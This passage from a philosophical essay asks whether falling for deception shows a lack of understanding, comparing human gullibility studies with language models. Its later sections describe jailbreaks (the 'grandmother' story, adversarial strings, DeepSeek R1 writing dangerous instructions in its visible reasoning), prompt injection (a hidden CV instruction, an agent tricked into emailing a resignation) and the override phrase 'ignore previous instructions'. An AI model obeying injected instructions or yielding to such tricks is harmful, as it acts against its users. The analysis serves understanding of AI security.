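Yu and colleagues' figures from Chicago help explain why repetition matters. Of the 203 people who spoke to the false official, 9 per cent had dementia. Among those who trusted him, 14 per cent did, so being deceived once was weak evidence of dementia. If the same people had received two more calls, with the same chances of trusting each one, about 30 per cent of those who trusted all three callers would have had dementia. The real figure would probably be lower, because some healthy people are consistently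 trusting. Fraudsters also return to people who have paid before, so repeated losses partly reflect how often someone is approached.

A change in behaviour helps to rule out that kind of lifelong trust. A woman who has always lent money to strangers may simply be generous, but a retired auditor who used to check every bill would worry her family more if she started doing the same. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (2012), Boyle and colleagues found that people without dementia were more susceptible to scams if their cognition had declined faster in earlier years. A decline one standard deviation faster had about the same effect as being five years older. Comparing people with their own past is less helpful in lifelong conditions, because someone like B may never have been better at recognising exploitation.

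Contract law doesn't fit this pattern. The Sierra Leonean woman didn't have to show that anyone had deceived her before, that she had become more trusting or that she had a medical condition. She had signed a conveyance believing it was a guarantee, a completely different kind of document, and the courts needed no other evidence that she hadn't understood it. If she had known it was a conveyance and signed because of a false promise of payment, even a lifetime of similar mistakes wouldn't have shown that she misunderstood what kind of document it was.

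## When psychologists and philosophers have read compliance as absence of thought

Courts and doctors look for specific evidence, such as a brain disease or the wrong kind of document, before they decide that a deceived person didn't understand. Some psychologists and philosophers have drawn broader conclusions from the behaviour of healthy adults. The most famous example is an experiment at a library photocopier.

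### "Because I have to make copies"

In the 1970s an experimenter sat in the library of the City University of New York's Graduate Center and waited for people to put their papers on the copier. Just before they paid, the experimenter asked to go first, with either five pages or twenty. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

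Some people heard only a request to use the copier and the number of pages. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is phrased as a reason but adds no information, since the request already implies it.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
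| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but for large ones it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agreed to small favours out of a habit of accepting any request that came with a reason, and that they listened to the reason itself when the favour would take more of their time.

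The researchers called the habitual responses "mindless", by which they meant that people behaved as if they had thought about the request but hadn't paid attention to the details that mattered. They weren't denying that people understood, since anyone at that copier could have explained what was wrong with "because I have to make copies". Langer's later article *Matters of mind* (1992) describes mindlessness as relying too much on old categories and missing what is new in a situation. That is a fair description of Troy Hunt typing his password into a page that looked like one he had used before.

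The researchers also tested written requests. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68 per cent were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which didn't exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form.

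In another experiment, they posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. The doctors returned 55 per cent of the questionnaires when the covering letter was conventional in form and 32 per cent when it wasn't. For the other group, the figures were 20 per cent with the conventional letter and 37 per cent with the unconventional one. The researchers had expected the doctors to respond more to a letter's form because they had more experience of formal correspondence. If the researchers were right, education can strengthen a habit that a con artist could use.

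But a secretary who returned the memo had read it, noted the room number and put it in the internal mail. She may have thought it was silly and decided sending it back was less trouble than asking about it. Langer and colleagues also admitted that people might have been thinking about something else.

### How well the photocopier result has lasted

The small-favour result comes from only 30 people. Fourteen of 15 agreed after hearing an empty reason, and nine of 15 agreed without one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The theory also requires the empty reason to help more with small favours than with large ones. The gap between those two effects is also 33 points, but with a standard error of 19 it could easily be due to chance.

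When small and large favours are combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed to the plain request and 50 per cent agreed after the empty reason. Other writers have made the result sound much stronger. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that people rejected plain requests and accepted almost anything that had the form of an explanation. Liberman suggests that people may have granted a small favour out of pity or amusement at such a silly reason, which would mean they had listened to it.

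Valerie Folkes challenged the theory in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). If people agree to any small favour that comes with a reason, a bad reason should work as well as a good one. In her first study, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies failed to reproduce the 1978 results. Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear, although a rude reason might be unusual enough to make an inattentive person start listening.

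Gelman quotes Langer and her colleagues as replying that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not". This is consistent with their original results, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can predict which requests people will think about. One such prediction was that it depends on the size of the favour, but an experiment with 120 people was too small to settle this.

In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) found only one published direct replication, by Key and colleagues in 2009. Its effect was about three-quarters as large as the original effect for small favours, but the researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues also sent 273 Finnish students daily reminders to wear an activity monitor, about half of which began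 with a reason. The reasons made no difference to how long students wore the monitors. But these students had already agreed to wear them, so the trial is weak evidence of how people respond to a stranger's request.

Measuring attention separately would be better than inferring its absence from compliance. Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017), in *Mindlessly Polite*, tried this with 79 visitors to a German university library, who took a quiz with small cash prizes. Some were then surprised to find that the quiz paid for wrong answers and gave nothing for right ones. Afterwards a woman asked each visitor to sign a petition demanding that students be free to choose which public transport they took to the university, a freedom they already had.

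Of those surprised, 70 per cent signed the petition, compared with 44 per cent of the others. They also asked fewer questions and remembered fewer details, which suggests they had paid less attention. Yet most had taken in the request, since 75 per cent could say afterwards what the petition was for, not significantly fewer than the 85 per cent in the other group. Kaczmarek and Steffens acknowledge that someone may understand a request perfectly and be too shy to refuse. Signing for that reason would be a harmless example of knowing compliance.

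### Cialdini's turkeys

In *Influence*, Robert Cialdini compares the people at the photocopier with a mother turkey. A turkey recognises her chicks largely by their cheeping. In an experiment he describes, a turkey attacked a stuffed polecat, one of her natural enemies, but sheltered it when a recorder inside it played chicks' cheeping. Biologists call this a fixed-action pattern, a sequence of behaviour that runs in much the same way whenever a particular signal triggers it.

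Cialdini argues that people have similar triggers. They may take a high price as a sign of quality or a title as a sign of expertise, and a con artist can imitate these signs as the recorder imitated the chicks. He adds that human patterns are mostly learned, more flexible than those of other animals, and responsive to more signals. He also thinks such shortcuts usually serve people well, because nobody has time to investigate every price and title.

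So Cialdini thinks people often comply without deliberating, even though they are able to deliberate. One of his sources is an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played American students a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. When students thought the examination might start the next year, the quality of the arguments had the larger effect on their opinions. When they thought it was ten years away, they could still follow the arguments but had less reason to, and the supposed source of the case, either experts or a high-school class, had the larger effect.

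Unlike the turkey, a person can normally stop responding to a false signal once someone explains the trick. Explanations didn't stop EAD, the Australian woman who paid her false friends, but nothing suggests that the people at the photocopier had a similar difficulty.

However, high stakes don't always make people deliberate. Cialdini describes "captainitis", in which an airliner's crew fails to correct an obvious error by the captain, although their lives depend on it. The nurses who accepted Dr Smith's order also had a patient's safety to consider. But a nurse or co-pilot may notice the mistake and still hesitate to contradict a superior, whereas people at a photocopier have little to fear from the person they refuse.

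### Whether errors reveal incompetence

During the 1970s, Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people make predictable mistakes about probability, and some readers concluded that ordinary people are irrational. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen rejected this conclusion in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). He borrowed from linguistics the distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). For example, a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language.

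Cohen argued that the final evidence for which rules of reasoning are correct is what ordinary people find acceptable in particular cases. Theorists then organise these judgments into a consistent system. A psychologist describing people's competence at reasoning has to rely on the same judgments, just as a linguist relies on what native speakers find grammatical. Cohen concluded that the rules and the competence have to agree, so if someone breaks a rule in an experiment, the cause must be something other than faulty competence, such as distraction, a misleading question, a lack of mathematical training or an experimenter who has chosen the wrong rule.

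One of Cohen's examples was a puzzle about taxis. Suppose 85 per cent of a town's taxis are blue and 15 per cent are green. A witness to an accident says the taxi was green, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. People typically say there is an 80 per cent chance that the taxi was green. The textbook answer is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

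In 100 cases, the witness will correctly call a green taxi green 12 times and wrongly call a blue taxi green 17 times. Cohen replied that people might reasonably ignore the number of taxis of each colour, since it doesn't show that blue taxis are more likely to cause accidents.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already described a problem for this kind of argument in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Some people believe that a run of red at roulette makes black more likely, and might still believe it after careful thought. If people's considered judgments set the standard, the belief would then be correct. Cohen could answer that these people would change their minds if they compared this belief with their other beliefs about chance, but then the standard depends on judgments they haven't yet made.

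Bias researchers also pointed out that the errors were systematic, whereas slips caused by tiredness should go in all directions. But they didn't treat every error as a sign of incompetence. In *On the Study of Statistical Intuitions* (1982), Kahneman and Tversky distinguished errors of comprehension, where people don't accept the rule they have broken, from errors of application, where they accept the rule but fail to use it. Cohen would have agreed that the second kind leaves competence intact.

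In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for a way to tell momentary lapses from lasting differences between people. If errors were only lapses, someone who made an error on one problem should be no more likely than anyone else to make an error on another. They found that performance on many problems was correlated, and that people with higher scores on academic ability tests gave the textbook answer more often. Problems like the taxi puzzle were an exception, which gives some support to Cohen's suspicion that the textbook answer wasn't the only sensible one.

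The same approach is useful for deception. Most of the San Diego hospital employees who clicked on simulated phishing emails seem to have had occasional lapses, while the few who clicked repeatedly probably had a more lasting weakness. That weakness could be a habit of opening messages quickly or poor knowledge of fraud, and the number of clicks can't show which. Even on the harshest reading of these results, people who plainly understand email lack only a particular skill, such as recognising suspicious messages.

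### Trivial influences and the loss of knowledge

Someone who guesses the winner of a horse race may be right, but she didn't know which horse would win. Many philosophers think that knowledge is a true belief that comes from a reliable intellectual ability, such as good eyesight, memory or reasoning. This view is a form of virtue epistemology. In *Vicious Minds* (2014), Lauren Olin and John Doris argue that it has trouble with the evidence from psychology. Their argument has roughly these steps:

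1. A true belief is knowledge only if it comes from a reliable ability.
2. A reliable ability usually gives the right answer across the ordinary situations in which people use it.
3. Trivial details of those situations, which have nothing to do with the truth, often change people's answers.
4. Many of people's abilities are therefore unreliable, and many of the true beliefs that come from them are not knowledge.

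In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

A defender of virtue epistemology could describe people's abilities more narrowly. Someone might be good at judging statements only when the print is clear, the room is quiet and she is in the right mood. Olin and Doris think this preserves reliability, but that an ability with so many conditions is hardly an intellectual virtue. They therefore give the defender a choice between impressive abilities that people mostly lack and reliable ones that aren't very impressive.

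Ernest Sosa, one of the founders of virtue epistemology, replies that every ability depends on suitable conditions. A driver can be good even though she would skid on ice. This reply works well when the unsuitable conditions are rare or easy to recognise. It helps less with a con, in which someone has made unsuitable conditions look normal.

John Turri instead rejects the first step. A baseball player who gets a hit in a third of his attempts still owes those hits to skill, so Turri argues that a true belief can be knowledge even if it comes from an ability that often fails. But many people would hesitate to say that a witness knew the colour of a taxi if he identified colours correctly only a third of the time.

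The third step may be the weakest, because a trivial influence need not do much damage. If someone would answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly and a bad choice of print changes three of those answers, she is still right 87 per cent of the time. Reber and Schwarz's participants also probably had little idea where Osorno was, so the colour mostly influenced guesses. Some findings in this area have also not held up. A well-known experiment had suggested that people solve trick questions better when the print is hard to read, but in 2015 Meyer and colleagues combined it with sixteen attempts to repeat it and found no effect.

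The bank clerk with the forged letter lacked knowledge because his belief was false, so Olin and Doris's argument isn't needed to show it. The argument matters more for a clerk who pays Mrs Okafor's real son after seeing a genuine letter. His belief is true, but a decent forgery would have convinced him just as easily, and some philosophers would deny that he knew he was paying the right man. He would still understand what a withdrawal is and what the letter meant. A philosopher could accept all four steps and conclude that people know less than they think, without concluding that they fail to understand what others ask of them.

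### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people's gullibility has been greatly exaggerated. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), in which Dan Sperber, Mercier and colleagues argued that people have evolved ways of deciding whom and what to believe. If listeners had usually lost out by believing others, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have lasted. So listeners must have some ability to judge whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

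Experiments with children support part of this account. By about the age of four, children would rather learn a new word from someone who has named familiar objects correctly than from someone who has called a ball a shoe. Adults are often too cautious about relying on others. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people who received someone else's estimate typically moved their own only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving further would have made it more accurate.

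Mercier also argues that mass persuasion is much less effective than people assume. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns. Their best estimate was that letters, visits and other campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. But voters usually know which party they prefer and hear from both sides, while a fraud victim may hear from only one person about something unfamiliar.

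The success of an absurd scam can be misleading evidence that people are gullible. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the computer scientist Cormac Herley proposed that an implausible email saves the scammer work by putting off people who would never pay. Suppose a believable email brings 1,000 replies and ten payments, while a ridiculous one brings 30 replies and eight payments. If each reply takes an hour to deal with, the scammer works about four hours per payment with the ridiculous email and a hundred with the believable one. The ridiculous email would succeed by finding a few unusual people, so we could infer little about everyone else from its success.

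In an older theory associated with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, people believe a statement as soon as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993). Participants read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, then suggested prison sentences. Distracted participants suggested sentences nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false statements had little effect on undistracted participants. The theory would help explain why con artists hurry and interrupt their victims.

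The effect seems to depend on what people already know. In 2009 Tobias Richter and colleagues found that distraction didn't stop people from rejecting statements that clearly contradicted their knowledge, such as a claim that soft soap is edible. A con artist can still exploit the effect, because a victim rarely knows anything that contradicts the name or job a stranger gives.

People are also poor at detecting lies from the way someone speaks. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined many experiments and found that people were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Participants recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argued from such results in 2013 that people can usually rely on what others tell them because most speakers are honest, not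 because listeners are vigilant. Sperber replied that speakers are honest partly because vigilant listeners may catch a lie later and stop trusting them.

Sperber's explanation works best among people who will meet again. A con artist can disappear before anyone discovers the lie, then use another name with the next victim. The victim has to judge him on the evidence available at the time, which he may have prepared. The clerk whom Stanley Rifkin deceived checked his identity, so Mercier's view fits her better than any theory that she wasn't thinking. But the check didn't stop the theft, because Rifkin had already obtained the bank's security code.

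## Whether a model's gullibility shows that it does not understand

Someone who sees a chatbot recite dangerous instructions in the voice of a dead grandmother may well conclude that it has no idea what it is doing. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A trick led the model to comply with a request that it should have refused.
2. A system that understood the request and the situation would have seen through the trick and refused.
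3. The model therefore did not understand the request or the situation.

The argument assumes that the model was deceived and that a model that understood would not have been. The first premise is usually easy to check, but the second is false of people. The clerk whom Stanley Rifkin deceived understood bank transfers, and Troy Hunt was phished even though he knew enough about phishing to warn others about it. Anyone who accepts the second premise for models needs a reason to think that a model with the same understanding would do better than Hunt and the clerk did.

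Showing that the model understands nothing at all would require a further argument. The bank clerk misread one phrase, "cash this against Okafor," but he still knew what money was.

### Who has made the inference

An anonymous referee raised one version of the inference as an objection to Millière's explanation of jailbreaks. The referee argued that people see at once that the grandmother story is a ruse, because they know about grandmothers and bedtime stories and can guess why someone would want the instructions. A model may have memorised these facts without combining them well enough to work out what the user intends. This version is fairly modest, since the referee accepts that the model knows a good deal and doubts only how well it connects what it knows.

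Critics have made similar arguments about programs that recognise images. Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) describes a photograph of a panda that researchers altered too slightly for people to notice. A program labelled the original a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that such programs might have built "a Potemkin village", an impressive front that works for ordinary pictures but fails on unusual ones.

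Meincke and colleagues state that models lack understanding, but they don't infer this from their results. A model could have learned from human writing how people respond to persuasion whether or not it understands what it reads, so the rise in compliance fits either view.

### The worker at the drive-through

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan come closer to the inference in their January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore her previous instructions and hand over the money in the till. They say she would refuse because she has three layers of defence. By instinct, she has a sense of what is normal and is careful about large or irreversible losses. Through social learning, she knows whom to trust, because people remember who has cooperated with them and who has cheated them. Her job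 training covers procedures and when to ask a manager.

These defences help her judge a request by what she sees and hears, who is asking, and what her job allows. They also make her stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex".

Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce context to similarities between pieces of text. They add that developers train models to give an answer rather than admit ignorance, to please the user, and to handle typical situations rather than the rare one in which somebody is cheating, and that nothing makes a model stop and reconsider. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a child of eight or nine. They mention a story about an AI ordering system at Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, that crashed when a customer asked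 for 18,000 cups of water.

They are explaining why models are gullible, not arguing that gullibility proves models don't understand. They blame the overconfidence and eagerness to please on training choices, and the missing reflex on poor engineering. They also think nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models. A developer could correct several of these faults without improving the model's understanding of what a till is.

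The worker in the comparison also has help that the model lacks. The restaurant provides her procedures and her manager, and she would be easier to deceive without them. Schneier and Raghavan recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers train an ordering agent only on the language of food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. That agent would keep the cash safe even if it understood less than a general chatbot.

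Their description of models as working by text similarity may also be too simple, because researchers have measured separate internal signals for harm and refusal. The managers they discuss had all three layers of defence and still carried out strip searches on a caller's orders.

### Knowing the facts and weighing them

Millière thinks models often have the knowledge they need but can't weigh conflicting norms. He borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty and what a person should do all things considered. A man who has promised to meet a friend has a duty to keep his promise, but if he has the chance to prevent a serious accident on the way, he has a stronger duty to do that and should break the promise. Millière argues that training gives a model no reliable way to make such judgements.

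He gives the referee three replies. First, many jailbreaks use plausible stories. A pupil preparing for a school debate may really need someone to argue the other side of an offensive question. Even if the model knows she is honest, it still has to choose between helping her and refusing to write something hateful. Second, models can write perceptively about motives and deception, and can identify the grandmother story as odd when asked about it. Third, an outlandish story is rarely enough by itself. It makes the request look unlike the examples in the model's refusal training, but the conflict between norms ultimately produces the harmful response.

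The reply about plausible stories works for the debate but doesn't refute the referee's explanation of the grandmother story. The reply about recognising odd stories is less convincing. The referee complained that models fail to combine what they know when it matters, and a correct answer to a direct question doesn't show that they combine it unprompted. Charlotte Cowles would probably have recognised her own story as a scam if a friend had told it to her. If understanding a situation includes noticing its important features without help, she and the model both lacked some understanding, but neither did if it only requires recognising those features when asked.

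One of Millière's examples fits the referee's view better than his own. A user claimed to be in mortal danger and asked DeepSeek R1 for dangerous instructions. The model refused in its final answer, but it had already written out some of the instructions in its reasoning, which the user could read. It had weighed the request and decided to refuse, so its judgement seems to have worked. But it behaved as if nobody could see its reasoning, so it seems not to have fully understood its own situation. Alternatively, its training may have discouraged such content in answers but not in reasoning.

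If Millière is right, training a model to reason about its rules should make it harder to jailbreak, even if it learns nothing else about the world. OpenAI trained o1, an early reasoning model, this way. o1 blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer legitimate ones, but 28 per cent of attacks still succeeded in one test of the most effective jailbreaks. On a public testing site, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which didn't reason first. These results only partly support his diagnosis.

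Millière also considers the objection that people can deliberate and still fall for confidence tricks. He replies that people usually fall for them when they never start deliberating, because they are rushed, overloaded or upset, or don't notice a conflict. In better conditions they can step back and think, and training can help them do so. He says that officials who handle national secrets are remarkably resistant to social engineering. He adds that developers should aim for models that resist better than people do, just as we want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers.

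This reply fits Hunt, who was jet-lagged and rushed, better than it fits Milgram's distressed businessman, who wanted to stop but obeyed. Millière gives no figures for the officials, and training made very little difference to the hospital employees in San Diego. The comparison with self-driving cars is a sensible standard for safety but not for understanding, because a car could have fewer accidents than a human driver while understanding much less about roads.

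### The parity argument

The parity argument is that if being deceived doesn't prove that a person lacks understanding, it doesn't prove that a machine does either, unless there is a relevant difference between them. Critics therefore need other evidence, or an explanation of why the failure means more in a machine. The argument doesn't show that models understand anything.

Some of the best work on which differences are relevant compares people with image-recognition programs. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance that Cohen used to defend human rationality. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long needed this distinction. A baby may drop her toys because she has poor control of her hands, not because she knows nothing about gravity. In experiments, infants stared longer at objects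 that appeared to float, as if surprised.

A test that allows for such limitations can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that he couldn't learn language than his failure to speak would have been.

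Firestone recommends similar "species-fair" comparisons for machines and describes experiments that made them. Elsayed and colleagues used image-recognition programs that processed pictures through a simulated human retina. To fool these programs, the researchers had to alter a picture of a cat so heavily that people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog. Zhou and Firestone studied patterns of visual noise that programs had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people also had to choose from a list, they tended to pick the programs' answers.

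But some differences between people and machines remained. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone found no difference in the conditions that would explain the failure, so he thinks the networks really lack the ability.

A species-fair experiment on deception would put people in a chatbot's position. They would receive requests only as text, without a face or a voice to judge, and have to respond at once without consulting anyone. It could also give a model the advantages that people have, such as a colleague to ask or a way to check who is writing. If the gap in gullibility between people and models shrank, their circumstances would explain part of it. The cases of the nurses who could consult colleagues about an overdose and the shop agent that had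 to look up costs before quoting a price suggest that such circumstances matter for both people and models.

Buckner adds that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of people, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". One program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Critics took such behaviour to show that programs don't understand the problems they solve. But people who play the video game Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours at a time building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because the game rewards it. Buckner points out that nobody thinks these players have misunderstood the game.

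A player could also explain what the game is meant to be about, whereas the boat-racing program could only steer a boat. We have other evidence of the player's understanding, so his odd behaviour is only weak evidence that he lacks it. A language model falls between the two. It can explain why people shouldn't give money to strangers, but critics and defenders disagree about what such explanations show.

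Buckner is also suspicious of critics who demand "genuine" abilities without saying how to test for them. Some have argued that neural networks don't really learn because they can't justify what they have learned with formal definitions, but by that standard children don't really learn to walk. Millière's demand for "genuine normative deliberation" could have the same problem, but he lists what it requires: the model must notice a conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters, weigh them to resolve the conflict, and act on the result. All four can be tested, and Milgram's obedient participants often failed to act on the result.

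Firestone and Buckner wrote mainly about images and games, and Buckner deliberately left language aside. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends the concern about unequal standards to language models. It suggests that researchers apply these standards out of a reasonable wish to avoid crediting models with human abilities too easily.

Anyone who relies on a model's correct answers also risks that opposite mistake. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that a test designed for people may not be valid for AI, which can succeed through memorisation or shortcuts. A model may call the grandmother story suspicious because its training included articles about that jailbreak. Researchers would have to invent a new absurd story to find out whether the model can recognise one.

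### How much one failure can show

The parity argument is about proof, but a failure can be evidence without being proof. Let $C$ mean that a system complied, $U$ that it understood the situation and $N$ that it did not. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(N\mid C)}{P(U\mid C)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(C\mid N)}{P(C\mid U)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of non-understanding before the trick. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which compliance multiplies those odds. A system that doesn't understand can't comply more than 100 per cent of the time, so the factor can't exceed 1 divided by the compliance rate of systems that do understand.

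In Milgram's best-known experiment, 65 per cent of participants obeyed to the end. If people who understand comply that often, one failure raises the odds that the subject does not understand by a factor of at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5. Of the 18 nurses who could recognise the drug and consult their colleagues, 11 per cent were prepared to give the overdose, so a failure in their position would raise the odds by a factor of at most 9. The table also includes an invented trick that deceives only one person in a hundred.

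| Compliance among those who understand | Largest possible factor | Chance of non-understanding, if it was 1% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 61% |
| 11% | 9 | 8% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 99% |

The last two columns show that fair treatment doesn't require reaching the same conclusion about a nurse and a model. We have excellent reasons to think that a nurse understands her work, so even a surprising failure leaves that belief largely intact. Someone undecided about a model should change his mind much more after the same failure, even if he applies the same likelihood ratio to both.

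The figures depend on several assumptions. One is that the people in the experiments understood their situation, which is doubtful for the Milgram participants who suspected the shocks were fake. Another is that the rates are accurate, but with only 18 nurses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 35 per cent, so the largest possible factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 70. We must also assume that the model faced a comparable trick and that nobody picked this failure out of many unsuccessful attempts. An attacker who can approach the same model repeatedly will eventually make it fail, even if each attempt is unlikely to work, and can then report that failure.

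The maximum also applies only if a system without understanding always complies. If it complies 90 per cent of the time, and we keep the nurses' rate of 11 per cent, complying once raises the odds of non-understanding by a factor of about 8. But refusing once lowers them by a factor of about 9, because a system without understanding would rarely refuse, so the two results almost cancel out. If such a system complied only half the time, the same two results would raise the odds by a factor of about 2.5. Models often refuse a request on one occasion and accept it on another, so anyone who counts only the acceptances will overestimate the evidence that they do not understand. A refusal may be a trained phrase, though, in which case it is weak evidence of understanding.

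Several failures are not necessarily much stronger evidence than a single failure. Five independent failures on a trick that deceives 65 per cent of people would raise the odds that a model does not understand by a factor of up to 8.6. But if the same eagerness to please causes all five, the last four add little evidence.

Falling for a crude trick is stronger evidence that a model does not understand, because few people fall for such tricks. If one drive-through worker in a thousand would hand over the till after hearing "ignore previous instructions", a model's compliance could multiply the odds that it does not understand by up to 1,000. Falling for a forged board resolution that would deceive most shop managers could barely raise those odds.

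Crude tricks have also become much less effective. According to OpenAI, plain commands on web pages worked less well as models became smarter, and attackers turned to social engineering. The best evidence that models do not understand therefore comes mostly from older ones, while newer models more often fail on tricks that also deceive people.

### Tricks that would not work on people

A string of apparently meaningless characters can make some models comply but would have no effect on a bank clerk. This would be overwhelming evidence that the model doesn't understand if the calculation above applied, but that calculation assumes that a machine with understanding would resist whatever people resist. The assumption is least plausible for an attack with no human equivalent, and this attack has none because the strings are found by a search algorithm that nobody can run on a clerk's brain.

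A closer human comparison would be a guard who lets a stranger in after someone has put a sedative in his coffee. His mistake doesn't show whether he knows what a security pass is. The strings may likewise interfere with refusal without affecting what the model has registered about the request, which would fit the harm signals that researchers have found during such attacks. The strings are good evidence that a model can behave in ways that don't reflect whatever understanding it has. Millière sets them aside because a separate program can easily detect meaningless text.

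Even for images, a bizarre mistake may not mean that a program has learned nothing real. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained image programs only on pictures altered to fool such programs. The programs then did well on new, natural pictures. When the researchers removed the features that made programs vulnerable, the programs' accuracy on natural pictures fell. The programs had apparently been using useful patterns that people don't notice. The experiments tested only images, so the same may not be true of strings that jailbreak language models.

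Openly absurd stories are more troubling for those who think models understand, because these stories work through ordinary language. A person reading the grandmother story would see at once what the user wanted. The model may have recognised the danger and complied anyway, or it may have mistaken the request for fiction, which would be a real but narrow misunderstanding. Asking the model about the story in a separate conversation can't show which happened, because it might see the point there after missing it during the story.

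### Whether prompt injection is social engineering

Prompt injection suggests another possible difference, which is that instructions and data reach a model through a single channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form that asks for something harmless, such as a name. Programmers can prevent the older attack by marking which part of a message is the command, so that the database never executes the rest, but a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data.

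Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling it to approve him. The model may follow the sentence as if the recruiter had written it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for an attacker who lacks them. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent this in language models, so they should limit the damage. One suggestion is to give a model that is processing a stranger's email no more permissions than the stranger has.

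OpenAI compares agents with employees and similarly recommends giving them the controls a person would have in the same position. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though using one might not always be practical or affordable.

In a statement about the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* responds by rejecting the comparison with people. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. While doing this, the agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI said that the agent caught this attack after an update.

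The article argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. Companies can train people to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. By equating the two, OpenAI shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that people should accept gullible agents because they accept gullible colleagues.

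This is a fair point about responsibility, but it draws too sharp a line in explaining how the attacks work. The email that persuaded ChatGPT to send out an employee's details could work only because the model might follow instructions in an email. But the email also claimed that the assistant had full authorisation, which would have been pointless if any command had been enough. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the email with and without the false claim. If both versions worked equally well, The Decoder would be right about that attack. If the claim made the email more successful, some of the effect would be social engineering in the ordinary sense.

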